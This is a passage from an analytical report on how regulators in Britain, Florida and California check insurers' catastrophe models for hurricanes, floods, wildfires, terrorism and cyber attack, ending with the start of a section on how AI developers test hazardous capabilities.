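| 0.004 | 250 years | $0.31bn | $10bn |
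| 0.006 | 167 years | $0.39bn | $40bn |

Tripling the rate from 0.002 to 0.006 raises the average yearly loss by 70% but quadruples the 1-in-200 loss. The jump comes when the rate passes about 0.005. A longer event set would smooth the jump, but the 1-in-200 loss would still depend mostly on the rarest storms.

The historical record is too short to distinguish these rates well. The chance of seeing no $40bn storm in 125 years is 78% if the true annual rate is 0.002 and 47% if it is 0.006, so the absence of such a storm would be unsurprising at either rate. By the rule of three, ruling out the higher rate would take about 500 years without one.

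A supervisor therefore has to ask why the insurer chose a rate of 0.002, what physical evidence or expert opinion supports it, and how much capital the insurer would need at 0.006. An insurer that wants to hold less capital has a reason to prefer the lower rate, and its claims records are unlikely to show that the rate is too low.

### The standard formula and its alternatives

Insurers without permission for an internal model use the standard formula, which has the same parameters for every firm. It is cheap to run and easy to check, but it can fit an unusual insurer badly. For windstorms, it uses the value insured in each broad zone, so the result is the same whether the insured houses in that zone are strongly or weakly built.

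A full internal model replaces the whole formula, while a partial one replaces only part of it, such as the catastrophe calculation. An insurer could abuse this choice by modelling only the risks for which its own model gives a lower capital requirement than the formula.

The PRA's *Solvency Capital Requirement*, which contains the British rules on internal models, guards against this. An insurer must justify the limited scope of a partial model and show that the result better reflects the insurer's risks. The PRA can ask for a plan to extend the model to more of the business. Once an insurer has permission to use its model, it may not return to the standard formula for the risks the model covers. It must also be able to estimate the formula's result if the PRA asks.

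The insurer must also combine the modelled part with the rest. By default it uses the standard formula's correlations. With only two risks, the calculation is:

Total = √(C² + R² + 2ρCR)

C is the capital for catastrophes, R is the capital for everything else, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose C is £300m, R is £400m and ρ is 0.25. The total is £557m, less than the £700m from adding C and R, because the two kinds of loss will seldom both be extreme in the same year. If a new catastrophe model doubles C to £600m, the total rises to £800m. If C stays at £300m but ρ rises to 0.5, the total is £608m.

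The correlation is therefore another assumption about rare years, and data barely constrain it. Under one permitted alternative to the default, the insurer sets lower and upper bounds for the uncertain correlations and uses the values that give the highest capital requirement. This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, although the insurer chooses the bounds.

### The use test

Solvency II sets six tests for an internal model: use, statistical quality, calibration, profit and loss attribution, validation and documentation. Britain has replaced the profit and loss attribution test.

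To pass the use test, an insurer must show that the model plays an important part in how it manages risk and allocates capital. Managers who rely on a model to buy reinsurance have a reason to want it accurate, which they might not have if they used it only to satisfy the supervisor. Under the British rules, a model fails the test if the insurer does not act on its risk figures in time where action is needed. For example, an insurer whose model showed a dangerous concentration of houses on one coast could not keep selling policies there without acting on that risk.

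The board must understand the model's structure, limitations and main expert judgements. The PRA may interview non-executive directors to find out whether they do. It does not expect them to be technical experts, but they should be able to explain which assumptions affect the result most.

If an insurer uses the model for several purposes, the results must be consistent. This would make it awkward for an insurer to follow the advice RMS gave after its dispute with Florida in 2007, which was to use one view of hurricane frequency to manage risk and another to satisfy the regulator.

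The use test is only indirect evidence of a model's accuracy, though. Before Hurricane Andrew, insurers set prices using loss estimates that were too low.

### Statistical quality

An insurer's methods must rest on credible information and realistic assumptions, and must allow adequately for uncertainty. Its data must be accurate, complete and appropriate, and the insurer must update them at least once a year. The model must cover every material risk, and the insurer must check each quarter that it still does.

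An insurer can easily overlook that a catastrophe may raise the expected cost of its unexpired policies as well as causing immediate claims. The PRA warns general insurers that a model that ignores this effect may not meet the requirements.

The rules also limit how much credit an insurer can take for protection. Reinsurance counts only if the contract is legally enforceable, clearly defines what it transfers and gives the insurer a direct claim on the reinsurer. An insurer may assume it would respond to a disaster with actions such as selling part of its business, but only if it would realistically take them, and it must allow for the time and cost.

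The test also covers diversification, the reduction in required capital that comes from holding risks that rarely cause losses at the same time. The insurer must identify what links its risks and consider whether those links strengthen in extreme conditions. For example, hurricanes and share prices may be unrelated in an ordinary year, but a very large hurricane could push share prices down by forcing many insurers to sell at once.

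### Calibration and the explanation of profits

The calibration test concerns the 99.5% level, but an insurer may use another measure or time period internally if it can convert the result into a requirement that protects policyholders equally well. The PRA can also order the insurer to run its model on a benchmark portfolio, using assumptions based on outside data instead of its own. Running two models on the same portfolio shows whether they disagree about the same risks. Florida's Form S-6 does this with identical imaginary houses.

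Profit and loss attribution compares the model with what happened during the year. The Solvency II Directive requires insurers to review the sources of profit and loss in each major business unit at least annually, and to show how the model's risk categories explain them. If the categories explained only £30m of an £80m loss, the model would probably be missing something. But a year without a hurricane provides almost no evidence about how well the model captures hurricane risk, because good and bad models both predict that most years will be quiet.

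The British rulebook now requires an analysis of change instead. Each year the insurer must explain, with evidence, why its capital requirement differs from the previous year's. For financial years ending on or after December 31, 2025, it must send the analysis to the PRA.

This is probably more useful for catastrophe risk. Suppose an insurer's capital requirement falls by £100m, £30m because it insures fewer coastal houses and £70m because it assumes fewer severe storms. The PRA can then ask what evidence justified the second change. But an assumption that was too optimistic from the start would not show up, because it would lower both years' figures.

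### Validation and documentation

Validation is the insurer's own regular examination of its model. Validators must be free from the influence of those who built or run the model. They compare its results with experience, check the data and test how sensitive the capital requirement is to important assumptions, including expert judgements.

Comparing a model with an insurer's actual results is a weak test of its 1-in-200 loss. If the model is right, the chance of at least one year worse than that loss is about 5% in a decade. If such years are twice as common as the model predicts, the chance is still only about 10%. Even a century of results would often fail to distinguish the two cases, since the chance of seeing no such year is 61% if the model is right and 37% if such years are twice as common.

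The rules therefore also require stress tests, including a reverse stress test, which starts by assuming that the insurer has failed and works back to the most probable causes. Suppose an insurer in the toy model has $12bn of capital. Two $10bn storms in one year would ruin it, but that should happen only about once in 20,000 years. A single $40bn storm is 40 times as likely, even at a rate of 0.002 a year. The board learns from this exercise that it should worry most about the rate of $40bn storms, though the exercise does not reveal the true rate.

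The PRA expects boards to challenge the validation work and follow up the problems it finds. It cautions that extensive detailed testing may not help directors challenge the main assumptions. For example, a board could receive hundreds of pages on windspeed calculations and still miss the one judgement that determines the model's estimate of how often the worst storm strikes.

The last test is documentation. The insurer must record the model's theory, assumptions, mathematical basis and major changes, and state when the model does not work effectively. The supervisor can begin its review with these stated weaknesses, and is likely to question an insurer that lists almost none.

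### Catastrophe models bought from outside firms

Many insurers license catastrophe models from specialist firms and use the results in their internal models. The PRA applies the same requirements to licensed models as to the parts an insurer builds itself. The insurer must understand a licensed model well enough to challenge it, and must monitor its limitations.

A British insurer must defend the catastrophe model it uses, whereas in Florida the modeller defends its own model before the Florida Commission. The insurer cannot answer a question about storm rates by pointing to the modeller's reputation. It may have to defend calculations whose code it has never seen, so it needs other evidence, such as its own claims data, a comparison with a rival model or an independent expert's review.

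An insurer can also adjust the model if it can justify the adjustment to the supervisor. Florida forbids such adjustments in a rate filing. If the model understates damage to the houses the insurer covers, the insurer may have to adjust it.

Adjustments let an insurer correct a model for its own portfolio, but they also give it more room to choose a result that suits it. The British rules require the insurer's policy on model changes to set out who governs adjustments for model limitations and which ones count as major.

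### Approval despite known limitations

When Solvency II took effect in 2016, a supervisor could approve a model only if it met every test. An insurer whose model was sound except for one known gap had to fix the gap first or use the standard formula, which might fit its business less well.

Since the end of 2024, Britain has allowed approval with safeguards. An insurer can tell the PRA which requirements its model does not meet, explain why, and show that it meets the others. The PRA may then grant permission with a limit or an extra requirement to offset the weakness. The insurer must make all reasonable efforts to remove the weakness, and must report its progress if asked.

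As a safeguard, the supervisor can require a capital add-on, an amount beyond the model's result. Suppose a model produces a requirement of £500m but leaves out flooding after hurricanes. If the PRA judges that this flooding could add £40m, it can require £540m until the insurer improves the model. Solvency II also allows add-ons when an insurer's risks differ significantly from the assumptions behind its calculation, or when its governance is seriously deficient.

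The change gives an insurer less reason to hide a flaw, since admitting one no longer means losing the model. But the right amount for the add-on is hard to set. If nobody can estimate flood losses well enough to model them, the supervisor's £40m is also a guess. If the add-on is too small, leaving the flaw in place would be cheaper than fixing it.

If a model stops meeting the requirements after approval, the insurer must promptly offer a plan to restore compliance or show that the effect is immaterial. If the model is failing the requirements or is likely to, the PRA can request a plan to remove the deficient risks or business units from the model.

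### Changes to an approved model

Each insurer has a model change policy that separates minor changes from major ones. The insurer needs the PRA's approval before making a major change to the model or a substantive change to the policy. It reports all minor and major changes each quarter. Florida applies a fixed threshold to unplanned differences in every model, whereas British insurers propose thresholds and have to justify them.

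According to the PRA, most insurers define a major change by its percentage effect on the total capital requirement. The PRA considers it better to set thresholds for individual risks too. If an insurer cut its hurricane capital by 30% while a separate change raised its earthquake capital, the total might hardly move. The PRA also suggests treating some changes as major whatever their size, such as replacing an important expert judgement.

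Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 10% and an insurer makes three changes, each lowering the requirement by 4%. None is major alone, but together they lower it by 11.5%. A good policy specifies how to add up minor changes, over what period, and what total counts as a major change.

### The supervisor's numerical indicators

The PRA uses its own numerical indicators where insurers' risks are similar enough to compare. They help it find assumptions or correlations that may be too optimistic and decide what to examine first. It also considers them when deciding whether to grant permission and whether to require safeguards.

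The PRA says its decision does not depend on a model meeting any particular number on the indicators, because insurers have different risks and a model can look weak in one part but be sound as a whole. Insurers could also design their models to meet a fixed pass mark, much as a modeller could design a model around Florida's published tests.

Comparing insurers' figures is probably hardest for catastrophes. Two insurers that hold the same government bond face the same loss if its price falls, but two that insure houses in the same county may cover very different buildings, with different deductibles and reinsurance. A low figure may reflect a safer portfolio or a more optimistic model, and the supervisor has to look inside the model to find out which.

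### What British stress tests found

The PRA also tests groups of insurers against common scenarios. Insurance Insider's *PRA flags cat model 'weakness' after stress tests* reports that the Bank of England called on major insurers to improve their catastrophe modelling after one exercise with four disaster scenarios. Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response* describes a letter in which the PRA found "gaps" and "limitations" in how insurers modelled cyberattacks.

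In May 2026 the PRA ran its first live exercise of this kind for general insurers, the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test. Over three weeks, participants received news of one simulated disaster after another and had to update their loss estimates. The scenarios included a financial market downturn, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a British windstorm.

The PRA published the results on November 23, 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026), the exercise covered 25 insurers with more than 80% of the British general insurance market, including the Lloyd's market. None of the insurers fell below its capital requirement. The market downturn reduced capital the most, lowering the sector's own funds from 183% of its requirement to 158%.

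Reinsurance reduced losses from the insured events by about 72%. The insurers' safety therefore also depends on estimates of how much reinsurers will pay and how soon. If the insurers recovered 62% instead, the losses they kept would rise from 28% to 38% of the total, an increase of more than a third. Some insurers shared reinsurance with other companies in their group, so it was unclear how much each could claim if several had losses at once.

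Estimates of cyber losses varied considerably, and insurers relied heavily on professional judgement. *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) also reports weaknesses in cyber data. The PRA plans to look further into how insurers estimate catastrophe losses.

The absence of any breach is reassuring about these particular events, but the PRA designed the exercise mainly to examine crisis management. Because a stress test specifies the disaster, it can reveal disagreement about the damage but cannot show whether an insurer has assumed the right yearly rate for such disasters. For example, an insurer could estimate its losses from the $40bn storm perfectly while wrongly assuming that a storm of that size happens once in 500 years.

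Outside modellers also took part indirectly. Verisk planned to supply its clients with simulated events that matched the PRA's scenarios. This should have made the estimates faster to produce and perhaps better. But if many insurers chose the same matching event from the same modeller, agreement between their estimates would be weaker evidence that the estimates were right.

Two months before the stress test results, *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) described the industry's complaints about heavy reporting demands. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance stress test before 2029.

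### Evidence that firms shade their models

A firm that calculates its own capital requirement gains from underestimating its risks. The best evidence that firms do this comes from banks, which also use internal models to set capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German bank loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). Banks moved their loans to model-based capital rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the new and old rules. The banks' models underestimated default rates. Loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often, even though the banks had assigned them lower risk for capital purposes. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models implied.

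In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, found that when a bank's equity fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported risk levels more often in the following quarter.

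All three studies needed frequent outcomes or several estimates of the same risk. A bank that reports the trading loss it expects to exceed on 1% of days should exceed it two or three times a year. An insurer should exceed its 1-in-200 annual loss once every 200 years on average, so evidence about the bank's estimate accumulates about 500 times as fast. If insurers skewed their catastrophe assumptions in their own favor to the same degree, researchers might need centuries of losses to detect it.

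Insurers probably understate their risks less than banks do. Many buy catastrophe models from firms that sell the same model to reinsurers, who have no interest in making risks look small. The use test also makes it harder to keep a separate model that shows the supervisor lower risks. But an insurer can still choose the modelling firm with the lowest loss estimates, or adjust a bought-in model only when doing so lowers its capital requirement. A supervisor could check for this by adapting Plosser and Santos's method, giving every insurer the same benchmark portfolio and testing whether those short of capital report lower losses.

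### Shared models and shared errors

Another objection is that approval makes insurers' models too alike. If a supervisor is more comfortable with familiar models, insurers may all choose them, and an error in one could then ruin many firms in the same disaster.

Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, tested how much this could matter. They simulated insurers and reinsurers that sold cover in four regions, each with its own random catastrophes. Firms used a risk model to decide how much business their capital could support, and went bankrupt if they could not pay claims.

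The researchers gave the firms up to four equally flawed risk models, each of which underestimated the risk in one region and overestimated it in the other three. In one setting every firm used the same model, and in the others the researchers split the firms evenly among two, three or four models. They ran each setting 400 times, with the same catastrophes at the same moments, so that the settings differed only in the number of models.

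The table shows the number of times that more than 10% of firms failed in a single chain of bankruptcies. Firms aimed to hold twice the capital calculated by their risk model in the first two columns of results, but only the calculated amount in the last column.

| Risk models in use | Double capital, with reinsurance | Double capital, no reinsurance | Single capital, with reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|
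| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

With reinsurance and double the capital, using four models instead of one reduced these mass failures by 63%, from about 10.5 per run to 3.9. It also raised the average number of insurers from 52 to about 68. With one model, about 50% more properties went without cover. Reinsurance had mixed effects, and with two or more models it made mass failures more common, because a reinsurer's failure could spread losses to the firms it had promised to pay.

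The capital margin mattered even more than the variety of models. Firms using four models had more than twice as many mass failures as firms using one model but holding twice as much capital. A supervisor worried about a shared error could therefore require more capital, with or without encouraging variety.

Variety also helped partly because each model's dangerous error was, by design, in a different region. Real hurricane models draw on the same federal storm record, so their errors may overlap. The simulated models were also equally good, so the results do not show whether an insurer should give up a better model for variety.

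It is less clear whether approval rules cause insurers to converge. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda, where the share using only one modeller's catastrophe models rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. The share using all three large modellers fell from 21% to zero. But these were Bermudian firms, and much of the change came before Solvency II took effect in 2016, so cost or mergers could also explain it.

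The paper overlooks the standard formula, a single model that many insurers share, when it describes Solvency II as requiring insurers to use certified models. Approving internal models could increase the variety of models in use if it drew insurers away from the formula, as long as they did not all buy the same replacement.

### How the regime differs from Florida's

The British regime examines an insurer's whole capital calculation, while Florida examines a hurricane model before any particular insurer uses it.

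| | Florida | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A modeller's hurricane model, mainly for setting prices | An insurer's internal model, including bought-in parts, for setting capital |
| Openness | Public submissions and votes, with closed sessions for trade secrets | Detailed documents for the supervisor, with a summary in the insurer's public solvency report |
| Test | 38 standards, common forms and an audit by outside experts | Tests of use, data, methods and calibration, with validation by the insurer and review by the PRA |
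| Sanction | Rejection, suspension or loss of approval | Refusal, a safeguard such as a capital add-on, or a plan to fix or shrink the model |

Florida's openness lets a consumer group or a rival modeller look for mistakes. Outsiders have much less to examine in Britain, where the public depends on the PRA's staff to notice a weak assumption. But those staff can study how a model fits one insurer's policies and reinsurance. The Florida Commission does not do this, so a model can pass there and still suit a particular insurer badly.

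A capital supervisor also has a middle option when a forecast is in doubt. When RMS submitted its five-year hurricane forecast in 2007, the Florida Commission could only accept or reject the model. A capital supervisor could let an insurer keep using long-term hurricane frequencies but require extra capital in case the forecast's higher frequencies proved right. The extra capital would cost the insurer money, but the supervisor could require it without first settling how many hurricanes to expect.

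## Certifying models of perils with few recorded losses

Florida's hurricane modellers can draw on 75 landfalls since 1900 and on claims from the most recent ones. Modellers of other perils have less data. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Experts Tap AI to Tackle Soaring Insured Losses* (2025) reports that flood models of the same risk have produced conflicting results, and that the number of variables makes wildfires hard to model. Holders of catastrophe bonds lose money if a specified disaster strikes, and some investors refuse to buy bonds that cover floods or wildfires because they distrust the models. Regulators have still had to decide whether insurers may use such models, and on what evidence.

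### Flood models in Florida

Most Americans with flood insurance get it from the federal National Flood Insurance Program, so private insurers have few flood claims. Hurricanes Helene and Milton had led to more than 80,000 flood claims by November 2024, and private insurers received only about 6,200 of them, according to figures in Insurance Journal.

In 2014 Florida's legislature passed a law on private flood insurance that gave the Florida Commission until July 1, 2017, to adopt standards for flood models, and the Commission finished two weeks early. It revises the flood standards every four years and the hurricane standards every two. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Flood Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains the current edition, which has 40 standards, two more than the hurricane edition. An extra group of standards covers hydrology and hydraulics,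 which describe how water moves over land and through rivers and drains. The Professional Team has two specialists in these fields.

Flood damage is hard to model because it depends on small differences in height. If water rises 18 inches above the ground at two neighboring houses, a house with its lowest floor 6 inches above the ground gets a foot of water indoors, while one with its lowest floor at 24 inches stays dry. Strong wind would hit both houses about equally hard, so a wind claim from one is better evidence of likely damage to the other than a flood claim would be.

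The standards require modellers to base vulnerability functions on available flood claims combined with engineering analysis, published research or expert opinion. Tests or site investigations must support any engineering analysis. A modeller with few claims can therefore supplement them with expert opinion alone, although the auditors review summaries of that opinion.

Modellers must also compare modelled and actual flood losses for five storms, from Hurricane Andrew in 1992 to Hurricane Ian in 2022, and map the extent and depth of past floods. Floodwater leaves marks on uninsured buildings too, so the mapping does not depend on claims. On other forms, modellers compare the model's 1-in-100 and 1-in-500 flood zones with the federal program's. Agreement with the federal zones is weaker evidence than a match with high-water marks, because those zones also come largely from models.

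Some of the rules rely on physics. Depth limits the height of waves in shallow water, but a modeller may not assume that waves reach that limit everywhere a storm surge goes, because buildings and vegetation weaken them as they move inland. A modeller can leave out the effects of water speed, flood duration, debris and salt if it explains why. It also need not model compound flooding, in which coastal and inland floods combine.

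The statistical tests for flood models are looser than those for hurricane models. The flood standards have no equivalent of the hurricane rule that compares the average yearly loss from simulated storms with the average from historical ones. Sampling error must be "negligible", whereas the hurricane rule sets a limit of 2.5%. Modellers must analyse sensitivity and uncertainty, but they do not yet have to run a common set of test floods. If the usual timetable holds, the first results on the form planned for 2029 will be due in November 2031, 14 years after the state adopted its first flood standards.

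A modeller must also compare its new model's losses, by county and by river basin, with those of the "current accepted" flood model, which in the forms means the modeller's own previous version. The comparison can expose a large change that the modeller has not justified, but it would not reveal an error present in both versions. Comparing rival modellers' results would be a more independent check.

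Karen Clark & Company's (KCC) flood model was the first to pass. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Karen Clark & Company flood model certified by Florida Commission*, the model estimated average yearly losses on existing Florida policies at more than $1bn, and losses from large events at more than $30bn. A $30bn flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year would account for $0.3bn of the yearly average, but most insurers would have no such flood in their claims records.

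KCC's flood model remained the only one accepted until November 2024, when the Florida Commission accepted an updated version along with models from Impact Forecasting and a group of universities. The universities' public model did not pass its audit on the first attempt. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report 2021 Flood Standards* (2024) records a five-day visit in May 2024 and a second visit in September.

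Although there is less evidence for flood models, the Florida Commission uses the same words for them as for hurricane models. It finds that an accepted model produces "accurate and reliable" loss costs and probable maximum losses, given current data and research. An insurance customer who sees only the list of accepted models would not know that this qualification matters much more for floods. The finding also has less practical effect for floods. Neptune Flood, one of the largest private flood insurance providers, told Insurance Journal in 2024 that it did not use these models.

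### California's review of wildfire models

California's review reaches a more limited finding. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, the state's insurance commissioner must approve property insurance rates in advance, and the public can inspect and challenge insurers' applications. Insurers long had to base their wildfire prices on past claims. Since December 2024, regulations have let them use catastrophe models as well if they commit to insuring more homes in high-risk areas.

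Past claims are a poor guide to future wildfire losses because a few severe years dominate them, and because the risk changes as vegetation grows and people build in new places. Laboratories can test how embers ignite a house, but a modeller must also predict where people will start fires, how far the wind will carry embers, and whether firefighters will arrive in time.

The review is called a Pre-Application Required Information Determination, or PRID, because its official product is a list of the information an insurer must submit when it uses the model in a rate filing. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure*, that information must show that the model uses established concepts and the best available scientific data. The rule does not specify how closely the model must reproduce past losses.

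Anyone can ask for a review. The Model Advisor, an official of the California Department of Insurance, decides whether to start one, runs it and issues the result, with help from outside consultants if needed. Participants disclose any commercial interest in the model and sign a nondisclosure agreement. They can then demand documents from the modeller and cross-examine experts. A modeller may decline to take part, but must still answer a subpoena. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the review takes 130 working days, or about six months. The result is valid for four years unless the modeller substantively changes the model.

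The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) is the state's counterpart to Florida's standards. It contains technical guidelines, disclosures and test cases, but the department describes it as a guide to what the Model Advisor may request. The Model Advisor can therefore adapt the questions to each model, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether two modellers faced equally strict reviews.

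Verisk's model was the first to complete the process. The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination (PRID)* (2025) describes 13 meetings with Verisk and the participants, who examined each part of the model. The Model Advisor supplied inputs for tests of how the results changed with vegetation, building features and policy terms. She concluded that the changes were logical and consistent with the methods and validation results Verisk had disclosed.

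Like Florida's tests of logical relationships to risk, these tests cannot show whether a model's losses are too low overall. According to the California Department of Insurance's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025), modellers run the test cases themselves and provide the output, whereas Florida's auditors supervise tests on site.

Five reviews had begun by early 2026.

| Wildfire model | Review began | Result |
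|---|---|---|
| Verisk, version 4.0.0 | February 20, 2025 | Determination issued July 24, 2025 |
| KCC, version 3.0 | February 27, 2025 | Determination issued by August 1, 2025 |
| Moody's, version 2.0 | 2025 | Determination issued by August 4, 2025 |
| Cotality, version 22.1 | March 3, 2025 | Refused May 30, 2025 |
| Cotality, version 25.1 | January 5, 2026 | Still under review in April 2026 |

The refusal shows that the process can stop a model. The California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025) cites the requirements to use the best available science, including on measures that reduce fire risk, and states that no set of information could meet them for version 22.1 of Cotality's model, released in 2022. The Model Advisor reached this decision after an overview, a demonstration and the start of work on the hazard component. Her detailed reasons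 depend on confidential documents, so other modellers can learn little from them about the standard they must meet.

Even after this refusal, an insurer can use the model in a rate filing if it publicly produces whatever information the commissioner requires. The Model Advisor's decisions are not final rulings of the commissioner, and courts can review them only as part of a decision on a particular rate filing. In Florida, by contrast, an insurer cannot use a rejected hurricane model to justify its rates.

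### Secrecy and the first wildfire filings

In Florida, modellers publish their disclosures whether or not an insurer uses the model. In California, the required information stays secret until an insurer files for a rate that relies on the model. Participants in California's review may see much more than the public sees in Florida, but they cannot discuss it even with colleagues outside the review, and must later return or destroy it.

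Before the rule took effect, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog (2024) objected that the rule set no uniform standards and did not require anyone to approve a model. The group's staff took part in the Verisk review anyway, and its *Broken Promise* later condemned the "approval" of secret models. Both complaints have some merit. The Verisk notice states that the required information "establishes the model meets applicable regulatory standards", which sounds like approval, but the department never had to determine that the model's loss estimates were accurate.

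The group also alleged a conflict of interest, because Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers, is the largest shareholder in Moody's, and the investment firms Vanguard and BlackRock hold large stakes in Moody's and Verisk. These stakes are weak evidence of bias, since Vanguard and BlackRock have large holdings in most big American companies, and none of the three shareholders needs to interfere with a wildfire model to profit from its investment. A stronger concern is that insurers pay for the models and may prefer ones that justify higher prices.

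Verisk pointed to the consumer advocates' participation and a public webinar as signs of openness. In *The First PRID*, the fire engineer Nathan Wittasek called confidential review followed by public disclosure "a defensible administrative bargain", but also a constrained form of public participation.

The rules on payment could weaken that participation further. Participants can claim their costs from an insurer only after the state has decided a rate filing that relies on the determination. If the Model Advisor refuses to issue a determination, there is no such filing, so a consumer group that helped expose a bad model would seem to have no way to recover its costs under this rule. Consumer Watchdog took part in the review of Cotality's first model. The participants in the review of the second were an insurance agency and a local fire-safety group.

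Insurers have since begun filing rates under the new rules. *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports Consumer Watchdog's finding that ten insurers had requested or secured $571m in increases. Only five had promised to sell more policies, 12,189 in total. The department called the analysis "incomplete and premature". The models do not account for all of the increase, because the rules also let insurers charge for reinsurance costs. Any filing that relied on a reviewed model should have made the required information public, which gives outsiders their first chance to check the department's judgement.

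California also plans a public wildfire model that outsiders can inspect from the start. An October 2025 law directs the state's universities and the insurance department to build it, according to Consumer Watchdog's *California to Create First Public Wildfire Catastrophe Model* (2025). The state's model review may change before the public model is ready. *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* (Jergler, 2026) reports that Jane Kim, who claimed victory in November's election for insurance commissioner, plans to review her predecessor's reforms and has proposed a mandatory public program for wildfire cover.

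### Terrorism and cyber attack

Attackers, unlike wildfires and floods, can react to defenses. Suppose two office towers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of an attack that would cost $2bn. The average loss is $10m a year for each, or $20m in total. New barriers at one tower would stop nine in ten attacks there. If attackers ignore the barriers, the total falls to $11m. If they all switch to the other tower, it stays at $20m. Even with a perfect measurement of the barriers' strength, a modeller would not know which figure to use.

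Quiet years also provide less information about attacks than about hurricanes. They limit the plausible rate of a disaster only if that rate has stayed roughly constant, which is much harder to assume for attacks because a new group may form or the police may break up an old one. In cyber insurance, the risk also changes as companies replace the software that past attackers exploited.

Parts of these models are easier to check. Engineers can test how an explosion damages a building, and insurers can find out which of their customers depend on the same cloud provider. But these checks mostly test estimates of how large a loss would be, and they do little to establish how often attacks will happen.

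No regulator appears to certify terrorism or cyber models the way Florida certifies hurricane models. The PRA can approve an insurer's internal model that has a terrorism or cyber component, but the approval covers that insurer's capital calculation and does not certify the component for others.

Supervisors can instead measure how much an insurer could lose. Under Solvency II's standard formula, the charge for fire and explosion, including terrorist attacks, assumes the total loss of the insurer's most valuable group of buildings within a radius of 200 metres. If the insurer covers three buildings in that circle for £150m, £90m and £60m, the starting figure is £300m. The insurer can reduce the charge by covering less property in the area or buying reinsurance, but not by arguing that an attack is less likely.

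At Lloyd's, the London insurance market, groups of investors called syndicates back the policies. The firms that manage the syndicates must estimate each syndicate's losses from a common list of disaster scenarios, which has included large bombs in Manhattan and widespread cyber attacks. Lloyd's can then add up losses across the market and find syndicates with too much at risk in one place, without needing agreement on the probability of each event.

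Since 2017, the PRA has expected insurers to assess their exposure to cyber attacks, including under policies that do not mention them, and to run stress tests for losses as rare as once in 200 years. Someone must still judge how bad such an attack would be, and insurers disagreed widely about this in the PRA's 2026 stress test.

Insurers can also exclude losses they cannot estimate. Since March 2023 Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks, including losses from attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. These exclusions limit the insurer's exposure but leave the customer with the loss. They also create a difficulty for the insurer, which may have to show that a government was behind the attack.

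Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Insurance Services Office, which supplies insurers with advisory loss costs, used a model from AIR to estimate terrorism losses in different cities. According to the economists Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan, some US state regulators feared that high prices would drive businesses out of the largest cities. The office filed lower figures after negotiations, so the resulting prices were partly a political compromise.

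A 2002 federal law also made terrorism models less important to insurers' survival. Under the law, the government pays a large share of an insurer's losses from a certified terrorist attack above a deductible, up to a yearly limit for the whole industry. No equivalent program covers cyber attacks in general. In 2021, New York's insurance regulator advised cyber insurers to measure the risk of one attack hitting many customers, using stress tests based on unlikely but realistic catastrophes. The regulator did not set up a process for certifying their models.

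### Evidence and findings by peril

The table compares the evidence for each peril with the finding that regulators have been willing to make.

| Peril | Loss record | Physical tests | Component data | Expert judgement | Regulator's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane wind | 75 Florida landfalls in 125 years, with claims from recent storms | Wind measurements and engineering tests | Terrain, construction and insured values | Permitted, if auditors can verify the method | Strong: Florida finds models accurate and reliable |
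| Flood | Mostly federal claims, with few from private insurers | Observed flood depths and extents, and engineering tests | Ground and floor heights, drainage and flood defenses | Can be the only supplement to claims | Strong in form: the same finding as for hurricanes, with looser statistical tests |
| Wildfire | A few very costly years | Ember and fire tests | Vegetation, buildings and land around them | Needed for ignition, fire spread and firefighting | Moderate: California lists the information that supports a model's use, without a final ruling |
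| Terrorism | Few large attacks, by groups whose methods change | Blast tests | Locations and values of insured buildings | Supplies most of the attack rates and targets | None on the model alone: supervisors use scenarios and exposure measures |
| Cyber attack | Many small claims but few widespread attacks | Security tests of particular systems | Customers' shared software and cloud providers | Supplies much of the frequency and severity of widespread attacks | None on the model alone: supervisors use stress tests, and Lloyd's also requires exclusions |

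## How AI hazard proxies and risk models are checked now

AI developers have even fewer past disasters to learn from than insurers that cover terrorism and cyber attacks, so they test whether an AI system has the abilities that someone planning a disaster would need.

### Question sets, simulated tasks and human trials

The cheapest AI hazard proxy is a set of written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. A developer can run it on every new model and compare the scores. But experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice might not know what to ask or might not recognize a wrong answer.

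In a simulated task, the developer gives the AI system something to do and checks whether it succeeds. This suits cyber attacks, since breaking into a test copy of a program takes much the same skill as breaking into a real one. Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists cyber tests such as ExploitGym and one based on the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. The results show which model is better at these tests, but not how much more damage an attacker could do with it.

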